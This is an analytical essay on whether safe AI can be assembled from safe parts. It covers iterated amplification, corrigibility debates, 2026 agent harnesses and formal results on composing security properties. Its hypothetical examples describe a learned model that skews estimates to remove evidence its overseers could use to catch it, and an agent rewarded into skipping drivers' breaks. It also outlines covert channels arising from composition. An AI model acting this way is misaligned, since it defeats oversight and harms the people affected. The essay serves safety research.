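# Can a Safe AI Be Built from Safe Parts? Learning, Search, Logic and the Problem of Composition

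## Background: learning, search, logic and iterated amplification

Iterated amplification is a proposed way of training AI systems that become more capable than the people who oversee them and still try to do what those people want. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano developed it from 2016 onwards, starting with a version he named ALBA. It produces learned models, which are programs that get their behaviour from data or reward during training. Many AI systems also have other parts, such as the search through moves in a chess program or the rules of inference in a proof checker. Even if iterated amplification does everything Christiano hoped for, someone still has to check whether those other parts are safe, and whether all the parts are safe when they run together.

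### Three ingredients and a delivery van

Suppose a bakery owner uses a software assistant to plan how one van will supply twelve shops before nine in the morning. The assistant's ingredients are learning, search and logic, the general techniques that make it capable. A component is a particular part of this assistant, such as its travel-time model or its route search.

The travel-time model is the learned component. It predicts how many minutes a stretch of road will take, given the hour, weekday and weather. Its makers trained it on a year of trip records, adjusting it until its predictions came close to the recorded times. Its mistakes depend largely on what the records lacked. If no van ever drove School Lane at half past eight, the model's estimate for that trip is an extrapolation, but the output doesn't indicate this.

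The search takes the list of stops and a way of scoring routes, here the sum of the model's estimates, and returns the best-scoring route it finds. Twelve stops can be ordered in 479,001,600 ways, so a practical search may examine only the promising orders and miss the best one. It also has access only to the scores, not to the roads themselves. Among many candidates, the route with the lowest estimated time is quite likely to be one whose time the model underestimated.

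The logic component is a set of rules. The loaded van weighs 4.2 tonnes and Mill Bridge bars vehicles over 3.5 tonnes until ten o'clock, so the rules imply that the van has no legal route across the bridge before ten. If the premises are true and every step is valid, the conclusion must be true, a guarantee that neither the model nor the search provides. But if the rules still contain last year's weight limit, valid reasoning can approve an illegal route. Logic may also fail to settle a question in the time available. Logic-style reasoning includes formal proof, but also assigning probabilities to mathematical claims and long deliberation.

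### Aligned, benign, corrigible

None of the failures so far involves bad intent, and the field distinguishes intent from competence. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) defines an AI as aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. An assistant that buys apples because it believes its operator likes them is aligned, even if the operator prefers oranges. Learning about the oranges would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. Christiano notes that an aligned assistant could still make the mistake of building an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one, which matters for any scheme in which one AI helps to train the next. He gave essentially the same definition, under the name "intent alignment", in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021).

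He also calls the definition extremely imprecise. "Trying" can't mean pursuing whatever objective the training process optimised. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to say that humans are therefore trying to maximise it. He thinks "what the operator wants" is even more problematic. The word "aligned" may not apply to very limited systems at all, since it is unclear what it would mean for a system to be aligned with a person it cannot recognise or communicate with. The travel-time model looks like such a system, because it has no representation of the bakery owner.

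For such components, "benign" is a more useful word than "aligned". A benign system is not optimising for anything its user would object to, which is a weaker requirement than alignment. A printed table of travel times is benign simply because it does not optimise for anything. Christiano gives the example of a window, which is benign but does not protect people from what they might see through it.

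Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) describes a corrigible AI as one that actively helps its users find out whether they built the right AI, correct any mistakes they made, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in effective control. For example, a corrigible route planner would tell its users, without being asked, that it has no data behind its figure for School Lane. Other writers often use the word more narrowly, to mean that an AI respects an off-switch.

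A component can be accurate without being benign, aligned or corrigible. Suppose the makers keep training the travel-time model on each day's trips and score it by how far its estimates were from the van's actual times. Market Street is usually quick but erratic, while the ring road is slow but takes twenty-two minutes every day. If the model estimates forty minutes for Market Street, the search avoids it, no trip tests the estimate, and the measured error drops to almost nothing. The error would be the same whether the estimate was an ordinary mistake left over from one bad week or the result of training that had shaped the model to keep the van on roads it predicts well. In the second case, the model is optimising for something the owner would object to, so it is neither benign nor aligned. It is also the opposite of corrigible, because its behaviour removes the evidence the owner could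 have used to catch it.

### From one overseer to a sequence of agents

Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) presents the scheme as an answer to a trade-off between capability and alignment in training a component. Rewarding the assistant for results, such as the owner's satisfaction at the end of each month, might lead it to discover methods that no dispatcher ever thought of. But satisfaction is only a proxy for what the owner cares about, and the plan that scores best on even a nearly right proxy can be disastrous. Training the assistant to imitate an experienced dispatcher greatly reduces that risk, but it also limits the assistant to planning about as well as the dispatcher does. Iterated amplification keeps to the cautious kind of training and tries to get the extra capability another way.

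Iterated amplification begins with a human overseer, H, here the dispatcher. H trains a first agent, A[0], to do what H would do. For illustration, Cotra assumes that A[0] is nearly as good as a human. Christiano assumes less in his own outline, where A[0] is weaker than H and can do a task only if H can do it and the training algorithm can learn it. A[0] is faster than H, however, and many copies of it can run at once.

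Amplification uses those copies. H gets an hour to work on a harder problem, with three vans and sixty stops, and can consult A[0] thousands of times. H might ask one copy to group the stops by district, another to list the shops with narrow delivery windows, and another what to do if the bridge closes, then use the answers to decide what to ask next. Christiano's preferred version in 2017 was meta-execution, in which each copy handles only a small part of the input and the reasoning. In either version, the combined system, Amplify(H, A[0]), is slow and expensive, but its plans should be better than anything H or A[0] would produce alone.

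Distillation then makes the result cheap. The developers train a new agent, A[1], to reproduce quickly what Amplify(H, A[0]) does slowly. A[1] takes over as H's helper, the pair of them oversee the training of A[2], and so on:

A[t+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[t]))

H stays the same person throughout, and only the helper improves. The loop can start with an untrained helper that answers at random, because H can ignore it. The first round then reduces to copying H. Cotra compares the loop to AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that used its network to guide a search and then trained the network to predict what the search would choose.

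ALBA already had this structure. H trains A to choose the actions that would get the best immediate feedback from H. Since H's judgement defines the feedback, A should decide faster than H, but no better. The developers then use A to build a slower and better decision-maker, which becomes the overseer for the next round. The reliance on immediate feedback reflects an intuition that one can build agents which do only what their supervisors would want, and which therefore don't lie, because their supervisors wouldn't want them to. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), a retrospective, treats this intuition as a foundation of the programme in its own right. A reader could accept it and still doubt that the loop is a good way to build such agents.

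In *Iterated Amplification*, a guide to his series on the subject, Christiano describes the scheme as a general outline that can use different algorithms. One variant replaces the sequence of agents with a single agent that helps define its own reward while it is being trained. Christiano thought this more practical, but he saw a danger that the agent might manipulate the reward function, which might then reward further manipulation. To address this, he considered having H sometimes decide without the agent or consult an older version of it, both of which partly restore the sequence.

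In his January 2017 slides, *Scalable AI control*, Christiano (2017) asks that an aligned version of an AI be nearly as efficient as the ordinary version, and remain so as the underlying techniques improve, since otherwise developers have an incentive to skimp on alignment. For iterated amplification, he estimated the overhead as the extra training the agent needs, plus the number of overseer calls per agent call multiplied by the relative resources each overseer call uses. He said he would be happy with values like 10% + 0.01% × 1000 = 20%, where the overseer is called once for every ten thousand runs of the agent and each call uses a thousand times the resources of a run. No experiment supported these targets.

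### What has to hold at each step

The argument for safety is by induction and starts from the premise that H is benign. If A[t] is benign, then H working with many copies of A[t] is benign, and if that larger system is benign, so is the agent that developers distil from it. It follows that every agent in the sequence is benign. Christiano called this argument plausible but said that nobody had formalised it and that a complete formalisation might not be possible.

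Distillation has to pass on the overseer's aims without adding new ones, even on inputs unlike those in training. Christiano accepts that the agent may become incompetent on such inputs. If there is a flood that no trip record covers, the assistant may plan a bad route, but it must not start optimising for something else. The overseer's good intentions do not guarantee this, because an aligned agent can build an unaligned one by mistake. In March 2017 Christiano called this kind of robustness probably the largest technical uncertainty in the scheme. He also put the chance that the basic strategy would eventually work for model-free reinforcement learning (training by reward, without a model of the world to plan in) at perhaps as high as 50%.

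Amplification has to combine many calls to A[t] without the combined system acquiring preferences that none of its parts had. Errors can also compound, because an agent may be benign only with high probability. Suppose each call to A[0] goes wrong once in a million times, H makes a thousand calls, and one bad answer is enough to spoil the result. The amplified system then fails about once in a thousand runs. If A[1] inherits that rate and H again makes a thousand calls, the next amplified system fails about 63% of the time. Real failures might spread less readily than this, but Christiano accepted that error probabilities could grow exponentially through the induction, and that amplification would have to be strong enough to counter that growth.

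Cotra adds that at least some people must be able to keep improving their decisions without limit, given enough time, memory and assistants of similar ability. If adding assistants stops improving H's decisions, the loop stalls, however safe each step is.

Another question is what "still aligned" means once the agent is more capable than its overseer. The post *ALBA: can you be “aligned” at increased “capacity”?* accepts the proposal as good in practice but denies that "aligned" has a meaning apart from capacity. Even if a reward function perfectly matches human happiness in ordinary circumstances, and in the few odd ones that people can think up, that does not determine what it would mean for a far more capable agent to be aligned. This objection is strongest against defining alignment as having the right reward function. On Christiano's definition, an agent in an unfamiliar situation can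 still be trying to do what H wants, for instance by asking H. But H may have no settled wants about situations H has never imagined, and defining alignment by the agent's motive does not supply them.

Christiano responded to such worries in *Corrigibility* by changing the property that the induction carries forward, writing that he should have been arguing for corrigibility rather than benignity. A corrigible agent with a slightly wrong picture of its overseer's preferences wants that picture corrected and wants its successors to have a better one, so small errors tend to shrink over the rounds. Eliezer Yudkowsky held that nobody should rely on corrigibility unless it is simple enough to formalise and check, because a system that seemed corrigible below human level might reconsider the principle once it became more intelligent. Christiano replied that corrigibility would shape how the agent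 reasons rather than being a principle for it to re-examine. He conceded that learned corrigibility is as vulnerable to robustness failures as anything else learned. Corrigibility may therefore protect the sequence against gradual drift, but it cannot repair a round of distillation that produces an agent with no corrigibility.

### Why the scheme stops at learned components

Every step of the induction depends on training, because distillation transfers the overseer's aims to the new agent and works only on something trainable. Iterated amplification could in principle give the bakery a travel-time model whose estimates for Market Street are honest. It would not change the route search, which a programmer wrote and which would still rank routes by whatever scores it receives. It would not change the rule set either, because someone entered its premises by hand.

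Christiano said that the scheme does not apply to components that developers don't learn end to end, and that other techniques would need aligned variants of their own. Cotra's summary opens with the same proviso, that the scheme yields an aligned system only if search, logic and any other non-learned components also preserve alignment. Jessica Taylor (2017), in *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda*, also noted that ALBA was restricted to machine-learning techniques, and treated learning as a first step. One reason to start with learning was that Christiano thought at the time that an AI made from learning alone was the single most likely kind of powerful AI, though not a particularly likely one. He named model-based reinforcement learning with extensive planning as the likely sticking point. In this approach, a system learns a model of the world and then searches that model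 for good plans.

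## The proposal: a safe, composable version of each ingredient

In 2017, in the comments on Taylor's post, Wei Dai, a long-time writer on AI alignment, questioned the restriction to learned components, asking Christiano why the learned part must be aligned if a finished AI will also contain search and logic. Dai suggested that it might only need to be well understood and well behaved, so that a larger aligned design could use it safely. Christiano replied that the learned part should be "benign / corrigible / something like that" whether developers use learning directly or as part of a larger system. He wrote that he hoped to have "safe and safely composable versions of each important AI ingredient".

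In *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, Taylor describes Christiano's general strategy as looking at a proposed system that would do something bad and then creating an equally powerful one that would do something good. This helps explain why he wanted a safe version of *each* ingredient. A developer with this strategy can't leave out a technique that is hard to make safe, because less careful rivals will use it. Taylor complained that ALBA could match only rivals who relied on learning alone. Christiano's answer, in effect, was to keep the method for learning and look for safe versions of whatever else rivals might use.

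His remarks amount to four premises:

1. Powerful AI consists of a few general ingredients, chiefly learning, search or planning, and logic.
2. Each ingredient has a safe counterpart that works nearly as well.
3. Developers can join these counterparts without losing safety.
4. Learning is the hardest ingredient to make safe, and researchers should start with it.

Christiano held the first premise loosely, saying that a realistic design would integrate whatever useful techniques the research community found. In 2018 he restated the second as a long-term goal of finding an aligned analogue of every powerful AI technique. On the third, he thought search could be integrated into ALBA "in a straightforward way", with security amplification (making bad inputs harder to find) as the main obstacle. He found it harder to say what a useful technique for logic would look like, beyond running the agent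 for a while. Dai couldn't see the straightforward extension, guessed that Taylor hadn't seen it either, and asked Christiano, or anyone else who could, to write it up.

Much therefore depends on the third premise, which has little argument behind it. The thread comes closest to discussing it in an exchange about a toaster. Dai doubted that anyone could justify confidence in a reasoning process with an opaque learned model inside it. Christiano asked him to imagine a person who reasons well and also owns a toaster. An engineer less capable than the owner in every respect built it, and the owner watched the whole job. The owner has no theory of toaster design, but surely has good grounds for using the toaster. Christiano then asked whether it would be different if the engineer had supplied a relativity textbook or a SAT solver (a program that looks for a way to make a logical formula true).

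Dai thought the solver was safe for certain purposes, because its user can verify each answer. Christiano replied that answers produced by an arbitrarily powerful adversary didn't seem safe for anything. Dai asked whether one could at least use them to break encryption. The bakery example suggests a possible reason for their disagreement. Suppose the owner asks a solver for any legal route that meets every delivery window, and thousands of routes qualify. The owner can confirm that the solver's route is one of them, but this check doesn't control which one the solver picks. A hostile solver could pick the one that does the most harm in some respect the formula omits. Finding a decryption key usually leaves the solver no such choice, because only one key works. Whether a component is safe to build in may therefore depend on both the component and how much choice its task allows.

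### Why learning should come first

Christiano gave three reasons for the fourth premise. First, learning was already the dominant component of powerful AI, so it was more urgent and easier to study. Second, it posed much harder safety problems than the other techniques under discussion. Third, it appeared to be the hard part of the alternatives too, since he got stuck on learning when he tried to analyse evolution, brain-inspired architectures or reasoning.

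The first reason has held up well, and trained language models are at the centre of the 2026 systems described below. The second is harder to assess because when Dai asked Christiano why learning posed much harder problems, Christiano's reply addressed several of Dai's other questions but not that one. The third is a report of where one researcher got stuck, but if he was right, progress on learning would also help with techniques that don't look like learning.

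Taylor objected that "Agents don't just learn, they reason." She argued that ALBA can copy only the part of a system's strategy that learning explains, and learning needs feedback. This works for object recognition, where there is feedback on whether a guess was right, but not for philosophy. A human can grade philosophical answers, but only with a way of doing philosophy that didn't itself come from grades. She also described systems that people might have reason to think are powerful, even though they couldn't attribute that power to learning: one that closely resembles a human brain, one produced by natural selection in a single large world that nobody could split into smaller ones without losing efficiency, and one programmed directly by people who had come to understand reasoning well enough. ALBA had no way to produce an equivalent of any of these.

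The objection also applies to the overseer. Taylor argued that H deliberates during amplification, whereas ALBA aligns systems that learn. She thought this mismatch caused much of the difficulty in analysing the scheme formally. Christiano agreed that confidence in any alignment scheme would require a better understanding of deliberation, though he preferred to find out exactly which facts about it were needed rather than seek a general theory of good reasoning. I read this as a concession on the order of work, or at least on how cleanly it can be ordered, because although developers can build the learned components first, the argument that they are safe already depends on how H reasons.

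Dai had a more practical worry about the order. He had come to see ALBA as a source of insight into realistic designs rather than as a realistic design itself. In that case, researchers might spend years figuring out exactly how amplification could work, only to find that the final design didn't use it.

### MIRI's work: another ingredient or another route?

An obvious place to look for the missing ingredients was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose "agent foundations" programme tried to describe in principled terms how an agent should reason and make decisions. One of its topics was logical uncertainty, or how to assign probabilities to claims that follow from an agent's beliefs but would take too much computation to work out. Another was how an agent can reason reliably about a more powerful agent without simulating it. Christiano had written that he understood the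 programme as mostly about aligning the elements other than learning, which would make it a complement to his own work.

Daniel Dewey, who led the technical AI safety work of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, saw much less room for both. In 2017 he estimated a roughly 20% chance that MIRI's work on agent design would significantly help people build aligned AI, if that work matured and little other alignment research took place. Allowing for other research, he lowered this to about 10%. The main reason was an approach he called "learning to reason from humans", based heavily on Christiano's writing, in which developers train a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He thought that if this approach worked, MIRI's research would add little.

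Dai was puzzled that Christiano hadn't contradicted Dewey. But Dewey's view makes sense if one gives up the first premise. If a system learns its reasoning from people, logic is no longer a separate ingredient, so it doesn't need its own safe version.

Christiano replied to Dai that MIRI's approach was a substitute in another sense, because both programmes were trying to get around the apparent doom of learning, by quite different means. He caricatured MIRI's implicit view as saying that learning leads to doom, so researchers need an alternative. Dai took him to mean that aligned learning was the hard part and the other components were not very hard, which would make MIRI's work more valuable as a substitute than as a complement.

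Replying to Dewey, MIRI's Nate Soares argued that any system that reasons realistically about the physical world has to handle logical uncertainty, and that people who understand how it does so are better placed to ensure that its optimisation serves their aims. He expected this understanding to be particularly difficult to hack together late in development. As a comparison, he cited the decision in the early 1970s to have the C programming language mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. The decision looked small, but it was still a major source of security flaws decades later. Soares is describing knowledge that designers would use throughout a system, including its learned parts, rather than a logic module to attach at the end.

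Christiano and MIRI also disagreed about whether his approach could work. He gave it about even odds, and described MIRI's position as "obviously not". Rob Bensinger of MIRI thought part of the dispute was about which approaches look easy to begin with. He expected the average game theorist to find a framework of utilities and objectives much less strange than a scheme in which an intelligence bootstraps itself.

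Christiano argued that the two programmes would run into many of the same problems. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that weighs every possible program, has reliability problems like those of machine learning. MIRI would also have to break thinking into small steps, as amplification does, with each step simple enough for a computer to carry out. He concluded that anyone who solved agent foundations would definitely have solved amplification too. Dai disagreed, because a solution might be an instruction to search exhaustively for whatever scores highest on one's utility function, and H, who is human, doesn't have a utility function. I think Dai's argument is stronger, since a method for an agent with explicit values needn't be one that a person can follow.

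By 2018 Christiano thought that agent foundations would mostly defer the central problems of learning, unless developers planned to give up large-scale machine learning altogether. According to a reply from MIRI's side, Soares expected that aligned AI, if people managed to build it at all, would most likely combine ordinary narrow machine learning with things that don't look like contemporary machine learning.

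Much of the dispute depends on which part of a future system does its general-purpose thinking. If explicit algorithms do it, the learned parts are limited to narrow tools like the travel-time model, and iterated amplification applies to little of the system. If a trained network does it, a safe logic component plays only a minor role, although Soares's kind of understanding could still help people judge the network. Developers have so far mostly relied on trained networks, which supports Christiano's choice of where to start but doesn't show whether his method works on them.

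### Where learning stops and another technique starts

All of this assumes that the ingredients can be told apart, which Dai disputed in 2018, at least for a capable agent trained by reinforcement learning. Such an agent will presumably learn to do symbolic reasoning and run arbitrary computations, either inside its own network or on an attached computer. It could then emulate any other kind of AI, so competing with reinforcement learning would mean competing with every kind of AI. Dai saw no clear line between the thinking an agent has learned to do and an AI technique it is running.

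Christiano replied that he was competing with particular techniques, which at the time were model-free reinforcement learning and the kind of model-based learning used in AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero. He wanted an aligned version of the optimisation that the training algorithm does, "not all optimization that the RL agent will eventually decide to do". His rough test was whether the same problem would arise if a secure human, one whom nobody could corrupt or manipulate, took the agent's place. If so, the problem was outside his scope.

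Suppose the bakery's developers retrain the assistant by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for every delivery before nine, and let it write and run programs. It learns to write a route planner each morning. The planner leaves out the driver's breaks, so the van arrives on time but the driver is exhausted.

Dai's objection fits this case well. If the assistant had compared the routes inside its network, anyone would have called the result learned behaviour, and the driver gets the same result when the comparison is in a file. Christiano can reply that a well-meaning human dispatcher might write the same bad planner, so the failure doesn't count against the alignment of the learned agent. He can also say that the safe assistant still keeps up with its rivals, because an aligned agent trained nearly as well could write planners too.

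But it matters when the assistant picked up the habit of leaving out breaks. If it wrote planners during training, the ones that left out breaks fitted in more deliveries before nine and earned more reward, so the training algorithm strengthened the habit. That is the optimisation Christiano said he needed an aligned version of, even though its effect shows up in a separate program. If the assistant first wrote a planner after training, and had never been rewarded for that job, the omission may be an ordinary engineering mistake, which his human test puts out of scope. The distinction depends on which process selected the behaviour, not on where the computation runs. Someone who can examine only the finished planner may be unable to tell which case it is.

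Another drawback of the fixed list is that Christiano's reply supports only a claim about particular training algorithms, while the bakery owner wants to know about the van. To apply that claim to the van, the owner still needs the safe version of search promised in 2017 and some reason to think that an agent will use it when it writes its own planner.

The list also left out imitation of human experts. Christiano said that imitation raised different problems from reinforcement learning, and he doubted that all of them had clean answers. If human data mixed useful skill with malign behaviour, people who chose to learn from it would have to deal with that separately. He granted that his own definition counted this as an alignment problem, but he didn't think it was a particularly important one. Dai asked whether it was cheating to let the aligned AI compete only against techniques on the list.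 The question has become more pressing since, because language models get most of their initial training by predicting text that people wrote.

### How separate the ingredients are in 2026

Some recent agents still closely resemble the bakery assistant. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026) describes TheoryCoder, which has five components: a language model, a high-level planner, a low-level planner, a library of abstract states and actions, and a Python program that predicts what each action will do. The language model and the planners stay fixed. When a prediction is wrong, the system sends the error to the language model, which revises the Python program. All the learning takes place in files that a person can read, and we can at least ask about each component's safety separately. But the planners depend on what the language model wrote, just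 as the bakery's route search depends on the travel-time model.

Other designs keep the search procedure separate but use one model for nearly everything else. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that use language models to predict the effects of actions, contrasts two designs from 2023. In LLM-MCTS, the model proposes actions and estimates their results, while a standard tree search decides what to explore. RAP uses a single model as both the reasoning agent and the model of the world, and draws its rewards partly from the model's evaluation of its own work. On Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle, RAP with a 33-billion-parameter model outperformed GPT-4 reasoning step by step without search. Relying on one model for so much raises a safety concern, because a model with a blind spot may fail to propose the right action, mispredict the result and then approve the plan,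 with no independent component to catch the error.

A model can also write the software that surrounds it. Developers call this software a harness. It determines which tools the model can use, what information is kept between requests and how the system handles long conversations. *AutoHarness* (2026) uses tree search to find a good harness, and the language model proposes changes to the code based on the results of running it. The simplest result is a loop that calls the model and rejects unacceptable answers. At the other extreme, the finished code selects every action without calling the model, so the running system no longer contains the learned component. Even if the model was aligned, it only proposed changes, and the search chose which ones to develop further based on how well the code performed.

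A harness can greatly affect how well a model performs. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model on a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, where it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning state between requests and condenses long conversations.

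Those are the best scores from each harness, and they come from different reasoning-effort settings. The scores were 62.7% and 98.6% with both at the maximum setting, and 17.5% and 98.0% with both at the low setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a harness built by Nvidia also took another model, Claude Opus 5, from 30.2% to clearing every level of the same benchmark.

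These scores measure capability and don't show that a harness can change a model's goals. They do count against the first premise, because the difference between Astra's two runs was mostly memory, which isn't on the list of learning, search and logic. They also matter for anyone who tests components one at a time. According to TNW, the adapter uses documented features that any developer can call, so a safety test of Astra in the Standard harness alone would have examined a far weaker system than a customer could build.

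ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it execute its own code, and the result matched Dai's 2018 example almost exactly. Astra wrote its own tools for each game, including search algorithms, planners and models of the game's state. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program for navigation, then added one for combat, one for moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what it observed. ARC Prize saw no evidence that it tried to break out of its sandbox. Astra wrote the maze program for a particular game after training, so any fault in that program would be out of scope under Christiano's reply. Its general habit of writing such programs presumably came from training, so that habit would be in scope.

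If models write the other components, we can check what they write. *SEVerA* (2026) has a language model write agent programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The model's instructions include a postcondition, a statement that must be true of whatever the program returns, whichever path it takes. The bakery could require that no route cross Mill Bridge before ten. It would then hardly matter for the bridge rule whether the model that wrote the planner was aligned. The check would not protect the driver's breaks unless someone had included them in the postcondition too.

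## Which properties of parts carry over to the whole

A proof about the van's planner covers only what that one program returns. Christiano's third premise is that developers can combine several safe parts and run them together without losing the safety. Computer scientists have studied claims of this form for decades in program correctness, military secrecy, cryptography and data privacy. Some of the properties they studied carry over to the whole only under certain conditions, and others carry over with trade-offs.

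### What composition means

Let P be a property, and let A ∘ B stand for the system that results from joining components A and B in a particular way. P is compositional under that way of joining if, for every A and B,

P(A) and P(B) ⟹ P(A ∘ B)

The question "does safety compose?" has no answer until someone specifies the safety property and how the parts are joined. If the bakery joins legs of a route end to end and no leg uses a road that is permanently closed to vans, the route doesn't use one either. But the route may take five hours even if every leg takes under half an hour. A loaded van may cross Mill Bridge only from ten o'clock, so whether that leg is legal depends on how long the earlier legs took. Nobody can certify that leg on its own without adding a condition about what comes before it.

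Many useful results are looser than the formula above. The parts may have different properties from each other, or the whole may have the property to a lesser degree than the parts do, with a formula for how much is lost.

In *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (1994), John McLean distinguished several ways of combining two systems. In a product, they run side by side with no connection. In a cascade, one system's output becomes the other's input. With feedback, each system sends output to the other. On any single morning, the bakery's travel-time model and route search form a cascade. Once the makers retrain the model on the trips the search chose, the two form a feedback loop, which is how the bad estimate for Market Street survived.

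### Two harmless outputs that reveal a secret

Composition can fail with as few as two bits. Let s be a secret bit and k a key bit chosen by a fair coin toss. The exclusive-or of the two, written s ⊕ k, is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. One component publishes s ⊕ k, and another, which has no access to s, publishes k. Neither output reveals anything about s on its own, but anyone who sees both can compute s.

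Whatever the secret bit s is, each published bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so neither component reveals anything about s on its own. But anyone who sees both bits can work out s, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. The property "reveals nothing about s" therefore doesn't carry over to a system that publishes both outputs.

The pair leaks information because both components use the same key. If the second component published a different random bit, the pair would reveal nothing. McLean proved that the secrecy properties he studied carry over to a product of unconnected components. The example doesn't contradict him, because sharing a key connects the two components, even though someone who examined the wiring between them would find nothing wrong.

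*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) uses a similar pattern to prove that no list of individually safe agents can determine which groups of agents are safe. The exclusive-or example shows how the proof works. Two senders publish s ⊕ k₁ and s ⊕ k₂, and two key publishers publish k₁ and k₂. Suppose a pair is safe exactly when both members are on a certain list. The sender that uses k₁ is safe with the publisher of k₂, and the sender that uses k₂ is safe with the publisher of k₁, so all four must be on the list. But the sender that uses k₁ and the publisher of k₁ are then both on the list, even though together they reveal the secret s.

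This rules out an exactly correct list, but not an overcautious one. A list with both senders and neither key publisher never allows a dangerous pair, but it also excludes some harmless ones. Most of the positive results below similarly require more of each part than the whole needs.

*Pandora's Toolbox* also considers a monitor that reads the context of every agent, which would turn the group back into something like a single agent. This would be difficult if the agents belonged to different parties, each with its own safety checks.

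*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a result of the same kind about capabilities. If one agent can read the bakery's customer addresses and another can post to a public website, together they can leak the addresses, though neither could alone. The smallest such case needs three capabilities, two of which together unlock the forbidden third, and a diagram that links capabilities only in pairs can't represent it. The paper concludes that any architecture that validates components individually and then combines them has no formal guarantee of safety. This is right if validation covers only what each agent can do alone, but goes too far if it also covers what each agent may pass to the others, since a developer could require that addresses never leave the agent that reads them.

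### Promises that depend on one another

Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport (1993), in *Composing Specifications*, dealt with this dependence by giving each component a specification in two halves. Component i guarantees Mᵢ on the assumption that its environment satisfies Eᵢ. Its environment includes all the other components. To show that the whole system guarantees M when the outside world satisfies E, their Composition Principle requires that:

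1. the components' guarantees together imply M;
2. each assumption Eᵢ follows from E and the components' guarantees;
3. each component does guarantee Mᵢ whenever its environment satisfies Eᵢ.

The reasoning is circular because each guarantee depends on an assumption that itself depends on the guarantees. Abadi and Lamport showed that this reasoning is valid for some properties and invalid for others.

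In one valid example, two devices send each other numbers. Device A never sends a 1, provided it never receives a 2. Device B never sends a 2, provided it never receives a 1. When the two are connected, neither number ever appears, because each device could send its forbidden number only after receiving the other's. *Conjoining Specifications*, a later paper, builds this idea into the specification itself by requiring each guarantee to remain true at least one step longer than its assumption.

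The reasoning fails if the guarantees use "eventually" instead of "never". Suppose the bakery's order desk is guaranteed to close the day's order list eventually if the planner eventually publishes a route, and the planner is guaranteed to publish a route eventually if the order desk eventually closes the list. If each waits forever for the other, both guarantees hold, but the bakery delivers no bread.

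Their main theorem therefore requires every assumption about the environment to be a safety property, in the technical sense that something bad never happens. The guarantees may also include liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. They must include some for the system to be useful, because a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property.

Lamport, who helped formulate the principle, came to doubt that reasoning part by part is always worth the effort, and later wrote an article called *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder*. But often there is no choice. Heiko Mantel (2002) points out in *On the Composition of Secure Systems* that vendors are often unwilling to reveal how their products work, and a developer who rents a language model faces the same problem.

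### A loop that leaks

Secrecy doesn't fit this scheme. A system has noninterference if nothing its cleared users do affects what its uncleared users see. For systems whose behaviour is partly random, a common version requires that anything an uncleared user might see be compatible with any input from the cleared users. Daryl McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, showed that joining two systems with this property can produce a system without it.

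McLean retells the example with two systems, called Front and Back here. Front accepts secret jobs from cleared users and sends each one out when it is finished. An uncleared user may send Front a cancel message, which Front acknowledges. If no secret job is in progress, Front may or may not add the words "nothing to cancel". The uncleared user learns nothing about the jobs either way, because Front may have finished some secret jobs before adding the words, or may have left the words out when no job was in progress. Back works the same way, except that it doesn't acknowledge the cancel message.

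When the two systems are connected, Front sends its finished jobs to Back, Back returns its finished jobs to Front, and Front forwards the cancellation to Back. Any secret job circulates indefinitely, so it is in progress in either Front or Back when the cancellation arrives. An uncleared user who sees both systems report "nothing to cancel" therefore learns that no cleared user ever submitted a job, which is secret information.

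McLean also showed that the loop can make two systems leak even if neither leaks on its own. Suppose each system alone always finishes its secret jobs before a cancellation arrives, and adds "nothing to cancel" half the time whatever the cleared users do. Once the systems are connected, both reports appear together 25% of the time if there are no secret jobs and never if there are some. A malicious program on the cleared side can use that difference to send a message out. McLean puts the channel's capacity at about 0.17 bits per symbol (his own probabilities give 0.16), so sending one bit takes roughly six uses.

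Noninterference can be lost when systems are connected with feedback, but it survives when they run side by side (a product) or when one feeds the next (a cascade). Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference is composable without feedback, and gave a method of joining systems that preserves it when there is feedback. Another solution is to demand a stronger property. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes one called restrictiveness, which survives when systems are connected. McLean proposed a simpler one, separability, under which any behaviour on the secret side is compatible with any behaviour on the public side. Separability survives feedback, but it also blocks harmless flows of information from the public side to the secret side. For example, a separable system couldn't record public events in an audit file and send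 that file to cleared users.

Abadi and Lamport's principle doesn't apply here because it covers properties that one can check on one run at a time. Noninterference depends on what else the system could have done, so no single record of Front's outputs can show whether Front has it. One would also need to know whether the same outputs could have appeared with different secret jobs. Removing some of a system's possible behaviours can even destroy noninterference. For example, a system that may produce any public output is secure, but restricting it to always echo the secret input makes it insecure.

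In the Market Street case, the trip records were the same whether the model estimated forty minutes by mistake or to keep the van on predictable roads. To tell these apart, one would have to know what the model would have estimated in other circumstances. Being aligned or benign therefore seems closer to noninterference than to "never crosses Mill Bridge before ten", so there is less reason to expect Abadi and Lamport's result to cover it.

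### Security in any surroundings

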